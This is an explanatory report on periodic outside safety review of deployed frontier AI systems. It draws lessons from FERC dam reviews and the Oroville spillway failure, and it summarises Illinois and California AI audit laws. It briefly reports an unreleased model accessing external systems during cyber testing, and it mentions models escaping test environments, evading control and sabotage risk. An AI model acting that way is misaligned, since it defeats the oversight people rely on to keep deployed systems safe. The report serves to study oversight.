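# Periodic independent safety review of deployed AI systems, and the audit of how its recommendations are handled

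## The parties to a periodic safety review and what each does

A periodic safety review is a full reassessment of a system already in use, repeated at a set interval. Dams and nuclear power stations go through such reviews because they run for decades after being approved on the knowledge of the time. Specialists re-examine the original judgements and list what the owner should fix. The owner must then make those fixes, and someone else should check that they were made, because the arrangement is weak if the owner checks its own work.

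AI systems raise the same problem, but much faster. After a company tests a model, judges it safe enough and releases it, the system in use starts to differ from the one the company approved. Some of the changes are the company's own updates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, found that developers often update their systems without giving outside assessors the access to redo the risk assessment. A conclusion that was accurate when the assessors reached it can become misleading within days or weeks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that a large public finds abilities that a small team of testers missed, and that new ways of prompting a model, training it further or building it into other software can draw out more than the original tests did. Attackers also find new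 jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, which can undo a safeguard that worked on release day.

The standard for "safe enough" also changes. Anderljung and colleagues measure danger against what a person could already do without the model, and they take society's defences into account, so a model can become safer or more dangerous without changing. Companies also change their own rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI conceded that its safety rulebook was out of date and began rewriting it. Any approval under the old rulebook therefore rests on a standard that the company no longer considers adequate.

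### The parties and the papers they exchange

The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system and must carry out the safety measures. For AI this is usually the developer that deploys the model, and most of the debate concerns *frontier AI developers*, companies that build general-purpose models near the limit of current capability. Brundage and colleagues define "near" as performance no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a company can drop out of the group if it stops improving its models. They exclude companies that only build products on someone else's model. A hospital that runs a chatbot on another company's model is the chatbot's operator, but a recommendation to retrain the model has to go to the developer.

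The *reviewer* is the outside person or team that reassesses the system's safety and writes the recommendations. The *regulator* is the public body with legal power to demand information, approve or change plans, and penalise the operator. A government institute that tests models only by agreement with the companies lacks those powers, so it can act as a reviewer but not as a regulator.

Suppose a reviewer finds that a filter meant to block malware requests misses most of those that users spread over several messages. The reviewer writes a *recommendation*, a statement of the safety measure the operator should take, in this case making the filter read whole conversations. The operator replies with a *response plan*, which lists the actions and dates for each recommendation and gives reasons for anything the operator refuses or replaces. The operator might decline to scan whole conversations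 because of the cost and offer to suspend suspicious accounts instead. Some months later, someone declares *closure*, the decision that the recommendation needs no more action.

In a *follow-up audit*, a party other than the operator checks how the operator answered each recommendation and what it then did. Here the auditor might send spread-out requests to the version now in use, count how many get through, and measure how quickly the accounts behind them lose access. An engineer's note that the team has shipped the change would not be enough, because the change may not work or a later update may have undone it.

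Reviews normally happen on a schedule. A *trigger* is an event that requires an early review, such as a serious incident or a large update to the model.

### Four jobs and three ways of assigning them

The review cycle involves four jobs: finding faults, deciding what to do about them, carrying out those decisions, and checking that they were carried out. Who does each job depends on the arrangement.

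| Job | Company reviews itself | Company brings in an outsider | Regulator audits the follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding faults | Operator | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Deciding what to do | Operator | Operator | Operator proposes; regulator may approve or change the plan |
| Doing it | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Checking that it happened | Operator | Operator, unless the contract says otherwise | Regulator, or an auditor who answers to it |

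OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is largely self-review. It sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from models it has deployed, and the company itself updates the framework as its processes and the legal requirements change. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends separating the jobs within a company, so that different teams write, review and stress-test the argument that a system is safe. This should catch honest mistakes, but it probably does less against pressure from executives, because those teams all report to the same ones. Brundage and colleagues describe such pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule, and they do not count an internal audit department as independent. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a cautionary case, in which the authorities left too much of the certification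 to the manufacturer.

Self-review has some advantages because, as Buhl and colleagues admit, the company's own safety team may have more time and more hands-on knowledge of the models than an ethics board or other more independent body.

An outsider brought in to help with a safety review often takes over only the review itself. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, assessed the risk of sabotage by its own AI. Such an outsider can report faults and recommend remedies, and Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix some problems before the auditor publishes. But if a repair takes six months and the engagement lasts a few weeks, the operator alone decides when the repair is finished, unless a later engagement checks it.

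The third arrangement, of which rail safety has a working version, gives the last job to a public authority. People disagree about how much else such an authority should do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of those on domestic safety call for a single external oversight body with a clear mandate for auditing or incident response. Others would have private auditors examine governance and security under public oversight, while a public body takes part directly in the safety-critical tests of models. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors, arguing that governments struggle to hire and keep experts and that one institution should not hold all the power over AI oversight. These arguments are mainly about who should find the faults. A regulator that leaves that to others could still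 check whether the operator did what it promised, which is a narrower task than assessing a frontier model from scratch.

### Reviews, audits and other checks

The differences between an "audit", an "evaluation" and a "review" of AI matter when someone has to check an operator's work, though people use the words almost interchangeably. An *evaluation*, in the usual narrow sense, tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have run such tests before release, and developers fixed some of the problems they found. An evaluation is one input to a review, since it can show that a model will write working attack code but not whether the company has a sensible plan for that.

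In an *audit*, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the Anthropic report among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of the four assurance levels they propose. They also distinguish evaluation, which measures something, from *verification*, which determines whether a specific claim is true. A follow-up audit is mostly verification, because the auditor checks whether the operator has made the changes it claims to have made.

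Their glossary has no entry for inspection, incident investigation or periodic safety review, so this report uses those terms as older safety industries ordinarily do. An *inspection* is an on-site examination of the premises, the equipment and the people at work. For AI, it remains largely a proposal. Brundage and colleagues include short-notice visits to facilities and staff interviews in their highest assurance level, which they judge infeasible today.

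An *incident investigation* works backwards from one event to its causes. eWeek reported that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. An investigator would ask how the model got network access, which control should have stopped it, and where else the same gap exists. Hatz mentions a proposal that developers decide in advance which kinds of event are reportable, to avoid arguments afterwards.

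*Continuous monitoring* is the constant, mostly automatic tracking of things that change quickly. For example, Buhl and colleagues describe a developer that claims a certain success rate for its model's refusals, then tracks the actual rate after release. Monitoring is fast, but it covers only what somebody thought to measure.

A *periodic safety review* draws on all of these to assess whether the system as a whole is still safe enough by present knowledge. An auditor, by contrast, reports whether the company meets requirements set by law, an industry standard or its own promises. A periodic reviewer may find that the company meets all of these requirements but that the requirements themselves are obsolete.

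AI has few close examples of such reviews. Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers repeat a lightweight risk assessment of deployed models, for instance every three months, and again before large updates. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, OpenAI has committed to reconsider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. The operator is in charge in both cases. The periodic "deep assessments" of governance and safety culture that Brundage and colleagues want from outside auditors are closer to a dam's safety review.

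### The safety case

In nuclear power, rail and several other industries, reviewers go back over a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A list of the tests a company ran is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why passing them would mean the system is safe.

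Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for an imaginary chatbot:

- The objective is a risk limit: the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
- The argument is one of inability. The model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried.
- The evidence includes capability evaluations and a report by outside testers who attacked the system.
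- The scope states who has access, which safeguards are running, and how much improvement the argument allows for, including a year's expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software.

Once the model has used up that allowance, the case expires and the developer must write a new one. A reviewer can test whether the model has reached that point.

Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because sound ones are hard to write and review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Experience in other industries suggests that whether a safety case works depends largely on having a capable reviewer, since errors and confirmation bias otherwise go unchallenged.

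In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues called the safety case a living document, which developers should keep updating once a system is in use, either at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak. They left open when and how to do this, and listed the review process, including the role of third parties and regulators after deployment, as a subject for further research. In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* still described the debate over frontier AI safety cases as "nascent".

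The easiest safety argument, that a model is unable to cause serious harm, has become harder to make. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rest on this argument and expected it to fail as models improved. By August 2026 eWeek was reporting that OpenAI's models had reached a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A developer in that position has to argue from its safeguards instead. Attackers work on safeguards every day, so this argument needs checking more often than the one from inability did.

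### Which jobs may share a holder

Anyone who sets up a periodic review has to decide which of the four jobs one party may combine. Some of the six possible pairs are riskier than others.

Doing and checking are the worst roles to combine. An operator that closes its own recommendations can accept every one on paper and leave half of them undone, and nobody else is in a position to notice. Combining finding and doing creates a milder form of the same conflict, because the party looking for faults would have to pay to repair them. Deciding and doing fit together fairly well, because the operator knows its system best. Buhl and colleagues count it a merit of safety cases that they leave the choice of measures to the party with the most information and resources. But the operator may choose the cheapest remedy, so a response plan has to give reasons.

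Combining two roles also causes problems when neither is the operator's. A reviewer that also makes the decisions is in effect managing a system that someone else must run and answer for. A reviewer that later checks how its own recommendations were handled knows what it meant by them, but it has a stake in having been right, and if it hopes for the next contract, it also has a reason to be easily satisfied. A regulator that approves a response plan and then audits the result is partly assessing its own approval. Buhl and colleagues observe that regulators in other industries sometimes act as both reviewer and decision-maker, and suggest an appeals process or regular audits of the reviewing body as a safeguard.

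## How US dam safety reviews work, and what Oroville changed

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses US hydroelectric dams that belong to power companies, cities, states and other non-federal owners. Since 1965 FERC, or the agency it replaced, has required these owners to bring in outside engineers every five years to reassess their dams. The owner is the operator, the outside engineers are the reviewer and FERC is the regulator.

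Unlike most outside reviews of AI, this regime lets FERC reject the reviewers and requires the owner to answer their recommendations in writing. Even so, it failed badly at Oroville Dam in California, where a spillway broke apart in February 2017 and about 180,000 people had to leave their homes. A panel that FERC convened afterwards counted eight outside reviews in nearly 45 years that had left significant safety problems unaddressed (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018, *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness*). As a result, FERC rewrote its rules in 2022 to make the review cycle stricter.

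### One cycle under the current rules

The rules are in Part 12, Subpart D of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Review, Inspection, and Assessment by Independent Consultant* (2022). They apply to dams more than 10 metres high or able to hold more than 2.5 million cubic metres of water, and to any dam or water channel whose failure would probably kill someone. FERC's regional engineer, who handles most of the follow-up, can add other projects.

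Two kinds of review alternate, with one due every five years. A *periodic inspection* looks mainly at how the dam has performed since the last review. A *comprehensive assessment* also re-examines the original design and calculations. Each comprehensive report is due ten years after the previous one was due, even if the owner filed that one late.

| When | Who acts | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
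| About 18 months before the inspection | FERC staff | Send the owner a reminder |
| At least 180 days before | Owner | Submits an inspection plan and proposes a review team |
| Before any work on site | FERC's director of dam safety | Approves or rejects the team in writing |
| At least 30 days before | Review team, through the owner | Files a preliminary report |
| Inspection | Review team | Examines the records and the site |
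| By the five-year deadline | Review team, through the owner | Files the signed report |
| Within 60 days of that filing | Owner | Submits a response plan with a schedule |
| After that, with no fixed deadline | Regional engineer | Approves or modifies the plan |
| Every year until all the work is complete | Owner | Reports on progress |

The lead reviewer must be a licensed engineer with at least ten years' experience of designing, building and investigating dams. No member of the team may work for the owner or its affiliates, or have worked for them in the previous two years. Anyone who has ever acted as the owner's agent is also barred. However, in the preamble to the new rule, *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022), FERC explained that it would apply these restrictions narrowly. Its main aim was to stop people from reviewing work to which they had contributed substantially.

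If a team member has already worked on something the team must now examine, a separate clause requires the proposal to assign its assessment to someone else. Since the team must examine earlier safety reports, the clause seems to cover a returning reviewer's own last report as well.

The director can also turn down an engineer who passes all these tests, for example because FERC has rejected a report by that person in the past five years. This gives reviewers a reason to care about the regulator's opinion of their work as well as the owner's. Under the old rule, the owner sent in one engineer's résumé 60 days ahead, and the regulation didn't explicitly require FERC's approval before starting, although FERC gave it in practice.

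The preliminary report shows whether the team has read the file before arriving. If it hasn't, the regional engineer can postpone the inspection, and the owner can't use the postponement as grounds for more time. This check takes little effort, and AI reviews could easily copy it so that reviewers with only a few weeks inside a company don't spend the first week finding out which documents exist.

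During a periodic inspection, the team walks the accessible parts of the dam and studies the data on movement, seepage and cracking. The team also checks the monitoring plan, the emergency plan and how many people now live in the area that would flood. A comprehensive assessment adds a detailed review of the as-built drawings and the *analyses of record*, which are the calculations behind the owner's belief that the structures will survive floods and earthquakes. It also includes a *potential failure mode analysis*, in which a group works out how the dam could fail. A risk analysis then sorts those failures by likelihood and consequence.

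The final report must contain recommendations, a reasonable time for carrying out each one, and the status of every recommendation from the previous report and any older ones still open then. Each lead engineer signs and seals the report and declares that its conclusions are independent of the owner. If there are several lead engineers, the report must describe any disagreement between them, so the owner can't wait for a consensus text that omits the most worried engineer's concerns. A reviewer who finds something that needs emergency repairs must tell the owner immediately, and the owner must tell FERC.

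The owner then has 60 days to produce its response plan. The owner may propose an alternative to the reviewers' recommendations, including doing nothing, if it supplies a complete justification and a detailed analysis. For example, if the reviewers want a drain rebuilt, the owner might offer to install gauges and monitor it instead. The regional engineer can accept or change the plan, and the owner must then carry out the approved version. An owner that ignores a FERC safety directive risks fines, an order to stop generating electricity or the loss of its licence.

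### Who checks that the work was done

The rules clearly assign three of the four jobs in a review cycle: outsiders find the faults, FERC makes the final decision on the plan, and the owner does the work. They are much vaguer about who does the fourth job, checking the result. The owner writes the yearly progress reports. FERC's own staff inspect dams regularly, but Hendron and colleagues found that their annual visits did not examine in depth anything that looked like ordinary maintenance. The next review team must record the status of old recommendations, but it may arrive five years later.

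Modification projects also require the owner's chief dam safety engineer, or a representative, to certify to FERC that the finished work matches what FERC agreed to. At Oroville, Hendron and colleagues saw that this engineer had almost no part in rebuilding the spillways and doubted that he could certify the result without delegating the job. He also works for the owner, so his certification would not be independent.

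So Subpart D comes close to requiring a follow-up audit, but it gives nobody outside the owner's organisation a fixed duty to verify each measure once the owner reports it complete. An AI law that borrowed only the 60-day plan and the yearly reports would have the same gap.

### The audit of the owner's safety programme

A second outside check covers the owner's organisation. FERC requires owners of the more hazardous dams to keep an *Owner's Dam Safety Program*, a document that sets out who is responsible for safety and how the organisation manages it. If the failure of any of the owner's dams would probably kill people, section 12.65 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Independent external audit and peer review*, requires an outside auditor or peer review team to examine the programme, and how the owner carries it out, at least every five years.

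FERC keeps this audit separate from the reviews of individual dams. A review team checks whether staff at one dam follow the programme, while the auditor looks at communication, training and organisational structure across all of the owner's dams.

The owner needs the regional engineer's advance acceptance of the auditor, based on evidence of qualifications and independence, though section 12.65 has no test as exact as the two-year rule. The owner, its chief dam safety engineer and the responsible managers must read the audit report, and the regional engineer receives a copy. Unlike Subpart D, the section doesn't require a response plan within 60 days. The owner's safety staff also discuss the programme with senior management in a separate annual review, which may include corrective measures, and send the results to FERC.

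### What happened at Oroville

California's Department of Water Resources owns Oroville, the tallest dam in the United States. When the reservoir is full, gates normally release water down the service spillway, a long concrete chute. If the lake rises too high, water also flows over the crest of an emergency spillway and down a natural hillside.

The Independent Forensic Team (2018), a group of outside specialists that the department convened at FERC's direction, traced the accident to weaknesses that dated from construction. The chute's concrete was supposed to be at least 15 inches thick, but the drainpipes underneath stuck up into it, leaving 7 inches or less above them. The slab cracked along the pipes almost immediately. In places the slab rested on badly weathered rock and clay, and the steel anchors holding it down reached only five feet into this material.

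On 7 February 2017, water under pressure beneath the slab lifted part of it. The exposed ground washed away, and more of the slab followed. Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage while the lake kept rising. They then reopened the gates, but managers limited the flow because they feared that debris in the river would back water up into the power station. Engineers and geologists on the site advised against this. The lake rose 1.6 feet over the emergency spillway, which had never carried water before, and the hillside eroded so fast towards the crest that the authorities ordered an evacuation. Hendron and colleagues estimate that it covered about 180,000 people, and the Independent Forensic Team estimates about 188,000.

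The two groups disagree about how the slab began to fail. Hendron and colleagues think it plausible that water carried away soil under the chute for 50 years, until part of the slab sank a few inches and left a step that caught the flow and forced it underneath. The Independent Forensic Team thinks it more likely that water entered through cracks and joints and lifted the slab directly. The difference hardly matters for the review system, because both accounts depend on thin concrete and a weak foundation, and the department's records described both conditions.

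### Why the reviews missed it

The five-year reviews ran from 1973 to 2014. (The Independent Forensic Team calls the 2014 report the ninth, while the FERC panel counts eight.) The reviewers were reputable outside consultants, and neither investigation attributes the failure to their being too close to the owner. But the reviewers relied heavily on their predecessors.

Hendron and colleagues found that reviewers had treated parts of the job as updates of existing information. Reports described the rock under the chute as competent or excellent, but the geological map made during construction showed a wide zone of crushed and weathered rock where the slab later failed. The panel concluded that at least some of the reviewers had never looked at the original geology reports. They had also accepted earlier summaries of the design calculations without checking them against the structure as built.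 The Independent Forensic Team found descriptions that had been cut and pasted from one report into the next. It found no record that anyone had reviewed the chute's design, construction and performance in detail.

The hillside below the emergency spillway shows how one such error survived:

- Geologists drilled the site in the 1940s and 1960s and correctly reported deep, irregular weathering. The final geological report left out their detailed borehole logs and opened with a description of hard, massive rock.
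- In the early to mid-2000s, outside groups questioned whether the hillside would erode. FERC asked the department to investigate. A short departmental memo of 2005 concluded that the bedrock would not erode, although the borehole logs attached to it showed deep weathering near the crest. As far as the Independent Forensic Team could tell, FERC did not notice the contradiction.
- A departmental study of 2009 cited the memo and assumed that only 3 to 4 feet of ground could wash away. Its own table listed soil and weathered rock down to 36.5 feet.
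- The failure mode team of 2014 generally accepted this view of the hillside.

Anyone with the logs could have corrected the error at any point. Because each reviewer relied on the previous one, eight reviews gave far fewer than eight independent chances to catch the fault. A reviewer of an AI system could repeat an error in the same way by starting from the developer's last safety report and asking only what has changed.

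The 2014 analysis came closest to finding the problem. Its team essentially identified the chute failure that happened three years later, but ruled it out. According to the Independent Forensic Team, the 2014 team asked whether a slab failure would erode the ground back to the gates and release the whole reservoir, but didn't investigate whether the slab could fail. They concluded that the erosion would not reach the gates, and they may have been right. But they had defined the disaster too narrowly, because a broken chute also left the operators unable to control the lake, which was enough to cause the evacuation. They also judged the slab to be in good condition, perhaps because they mistook repairs from 2013 for repairs from 2009 that had lasted well.

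Inspectors had also grown used to the warning signs. When the spillway first ran in 1969, engineers found the large flows from its drains "mystifying", but later inspectors repeatedly recorded the same flows and cracks with little or no concern. Inspectors often looked at the chute from the deck above the gates, where they could see only its upper, flat section. The Independent Forensic Team still doubts that more frequent inspections would have helped, because everyone already knew about the cracks and thought them normal. It has more confidence in a thorough review of the records by people who understand how spillways fail, and thinks it likely that no true spillway expert had ever had a significant part in designing, reviewing or repairing the chute.

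The Independent Forensic Team acknowledges that this diagnosis comes with hindsight. Hendron and colleagues admit that the drain flows were hard to monitor and would have been difficult to link to a coming failure. The case about the rock is much stronger, because the reports contradicted a map in the owner's files.

The Independent Forensic Team thinks state and federal rules were vague about how thorough a five-year review should be. Owners paid for a limited review and then treated it as a full examination. One report also had to cover the whole Oroville complex, which includes several large dams. Hendron and colleagues suspect that the volume of material encouraged reviewers to look only briefly at anything that didn't seem critical.

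The department was confident in the spillways partly because the outside consultants it had hired over half a century had generally found them safe. The Independent Forensic Team thinks the department had some justification for relying on the consultants, but also found that it left too much of the search for problems to its regulators. The reviewers' own confidence rested partly on the department's account of the rock.

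### What the regulator let pass

FERC had chances to break this circle. Calculations showing that the gate structure and the emergency spillway were stable should have been on file, but the department said the originals were unavailable. Before 2014, according to Hendron and colleagues, FERC didn't press for new calculations and instead approved brief summaries based on historical descriptions.

In 2014 the outside reviewers finally asked for the analyses. The department proposed to update its earthquake studies first, and FERC accepted that schedule, so the results weren't ready in February 2017. FERC clearly let the department delay acting on a sound recommendation. The delay didn't cause the accident, because the missing analyses concerned the gate structure and the crest of the emergency spillway, and it was the chute slab that broke. At best, the analyses might have helped the people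 deciding whether to let the lake rise.

FERC's handling of the chute itself was also weak. In 1995 its staff verbally told the department to map the cracks and repairs. The department did so over the following years, but nobody used the results to ask why the same cracks kept opening. The department repaired the chute in 1977, 1985, 1997, 2009 and 2013. Following normal US practice, it classed the last two rounds as routine maintenance and did not submit them to regulators for approval. Whoever closes a recommendation has to ask what it was for, because the task can be finished without answering the question behind it.

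The Independent Forensic Team found that FERC and the state dam safety regulator both had too few staff for their workloads and were limited in the penalties they could reasonably impose. Officials at both said they had sometimes struggled to get the department to comply, although on average they ranked it around the middle of large dam owners. The state regulator was also part of the department that owned the dam. The team found no sign that the regulator was lenient, but thought the department may have taken it less seriously than it took FERC.

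An audit of the owner's organisation might have exposed some of this. FERC had recommended such audits since 2007, typically every five years, but the department had no written safety programme until 2013. The department was starting its first audit when the spillway failed in early 2017. Hendron and colleagues later judged that the programme existed to ensure compliance with FERC's directives. They found little in it about how the department would investigate a danger that no regulator had raised.

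### What the 2022 rule fixes

The new rule is strictest about copying from earlier reports. Reviewers used to be able to incorporate the previous report by reference and write only about what had changed, but FERC no longer allows this. When industry commenters asked whether a team could still read an old analysis and simply agree with it, FERC replied that the team must clearly explain why it agrees.

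For a comprehensive assessment, the Code of Federal Regulations requires reviewers to judge the assumptions, methods and results of the original analyses against current engineering practice, with new calculations where necessary. They must also compare the dam's design and construction with current best practice. If they disagree with an analysis or can't find it, they must recommend a new one. Under these rules, reviewers at Oroville would have had to work through the geology and the as-built drawings of the chute. Because the stability calculations were missing, they would have recommended new ones long before 2014.

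The rule also responds to the narrow question that the 2014 team asked. Reviewers must now consider what would happen, including to the lake, if a spillway were blocked, badly damaged or wrongly operated. FERC's engineering guidelines go further and count it as a failure when part of a dam doesn't work properly and causes harm, even if the dam still holds back the reservoir. Because FERC now approves the whole team, it can require a specialist for each important structure. Owners of high-hazard dams must now have an outside audit of their programme, which was previously only guidance.

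The periodic inspection, however, covers less than the old five-year review did. FERC argues that dangers won't go undetected for longer, because a review still happens every five years. That is true of new damage, but FERC's earlier guidelines told reviewers to check all the available analyses every time. Now a mistake in an original calculation can go ten years before anyone has a clear duty to recheck it. At least at Oroville, reviewers mostly didn't carry out the old duty, so the new arrangement is probably better, but it depends heavily on the comprehensive assessments being as thorough as the rule requires.

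### What it leaves alone

FERC largely kept its old follow-up procedure. The owner still has 60 days to submit a plan, the regional engineer still approves or modifies it, and the rule sets no limit on how long the work may take. A regional engineer could still accept the same schedule that delayed the Oroville analyses. The rule doesn't require the engineer to publish reasons for accepting a delay or to have anyone else review the decision.

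Hendron and colleagues had proposed a standing board of at least five outside experts, each serving for 5 to 10 years, to examine 5 to 10 recently reviewed high-hazard dams every year. FERC would already have finished with the reports on those dams, so the board would have checked the regulator's judgement as well as the reviewers'. Subpart D does not include such a board. When the National Hydropower Association, a trade group, asked for an appeals board, FERC answered that its staff had other sources of technical advice and needed neither an appeals board nor a board of consultants.

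Some commenters asked FERC to drop the yearly progress reports, and one industry group wanted response plans to cover only recommendations that relate to a possible failure or to the understanding of risk. FERC refused both requests. It pointed out that owners can already justify taking no action, and that the yearly report makes them reconsider the priority of whatever remains undone.

The panel also wanted owners to submit all repair work to FERC before starting it, so that they could no longer keep a serious defect out of view by calling its repair maintenance. Subpart D doesn't require this, although reviewers must assess the quality of maintenance. Companies that run AI systems make a similar choice when they decide whether a change to a model is routine or needs a new safety assessment.

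The rule couldn't do much about the shortage of specialists or regulators' workload either, and it adds to the cost. Owners of small dams in Alaska complained that FERC had underestimated what it costs to fly a larger team to remote sites. In response, FERC allows a single engineer to form the whole team for a simple dam, and owners can ask for exemptions or permission to skip the risk analysis. The regional engineer may also allow more than ten years between comprehensive assessments at dams that pose little risk.

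The change is also slow. Dams already in the system have until the end of 2038 to complete their first comprehensive assessment, almost 22 years after the spillway failed. FERC set that date by allowing time to phase in the assessments, then a full ten-year cycle, then two years for extensions and late reports.

Oroville may have moved to a comprehensive assessment sooner. Hendron and colleagues urged that its next review begin in 2018 and finish in 2019, so that it would also serve as an independent check on the rebuilt spillways. On that schedule, the following report would be due five years later, in 2024, late enough for the regional engineer to require a comprehensive assessment under the new rule. Hendron and colleagues also wanted separate reviewers for the structures that hold back the main lake and for the rest of the complex.

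## What laws now require of frontier AI developers

FERC can change a dam owner's plan for responding to its reviewers and then require the owner to follow the revised plan. As of December 2026, no US law gives a regulator that power over a frontier AI developer. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but it will not require anyone to act on the auditor's recommendations. California and New York rely mostly on what developers publish about themselves. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, but it is not required to review any model on a schedule.

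### Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The audits apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that the audits and the duty to have a safety framework for the auditor to check both begin a year later.

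This *frontier AI framework* is a public document describing how the company manages catastrophic risks. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, what it would do if a model reached them, and how it uses outside assessors.

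The company chooses the thresholds and the countermeasures. It must then comply with its own framework, review it at least once a year, and publish summaries of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. The company also sets the criteria, in its framework, for what counts as a substantial modification.

Every year the company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with these duties. The auditor's signed report has to include:

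- a finding on whether the company has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving the company's compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given the senior staff in charge enough authority;
- the audit's methods, the information examined, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

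The audit covers only section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework and publication duties. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that had violated both.

The company receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials can ask for the report, but the Act grants them access "with redactions", so they have no clear right to the full text. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information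 requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain some.

The Illinois Act doesn't require the developer to answer the recommendations, give dates for carrying them out or explain why it refuses one. No official has to assess the audit report. From 2029 the agency must publish its own yearly report, mainly on incidents and possible changes to the law, but it doesn't have to discuss the audits there. The next auditor can also ignore the earlier recommendations, whereas a dam reviewer must record the status of every recommendation in the previous report.

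Developers face some indirect pressure. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, withholds the report, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework. An auditor's finding that a developer broke its framework could therefore lead to a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share.

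A company could also respond to a bad finding by rewriting the framework. The Act allows this without anyone's approval, as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that openly lowered its standards would attract criticism, and the new framework would still have to cover the ten subjects. But the next auditor would check the company against the lower standard.

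### What a compliance audit can miss

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model on a set of expert questions about biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any model that gets more than 70% right. An Illinois auditor might find that the company skipped the test for one release, or that a model scored 74% and the company added the safeguards two months late. Both are deviations from the framework, and the report must describe them if they are material.

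Now suppose the company ran every test on time and the model scored 60%, but the questions are two years old and don't measure what the model can do when someone connects it to laboratory software. The company has complied with its framework. The auditor may notice the problem, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to give an opinion on whether the model is safe. The recommendations it provides for concern the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance".

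A safety reassessment would start from what the model can do now and what people could do with it, and would consider whether the framework itself might be wrong. The owner of Oroville Dam built its safety programme around FERC's directives and did not routinely do this kind of reassessment.

The two kinds of check overlap. A framework must describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, and the auditor must assess internal controls in detail, so a determined auditor could report that the company never questions its own tests. But that finding would be about the company's procedures and would not establish whether the model in use is dangerous.

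### California: published frameworks and registered auditors

Illinois took most of its law from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) gives the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it. SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up channels for incident reports and for confidential summaries of risks from models that companies use internally. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that SB 53 does not require an annual independent audit.

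*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. So far California has done more on disclosure than on verification, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

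Enforcement is also weaker than legislators first planned. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Developers may therefore not have to report a model that escapes from a test environment without causing harm, although such an escape is a warning that should prompt an earlier safety review.

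On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, which regulate auditors. Both concern "covered AI audits", which are again compliance audits and cover the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

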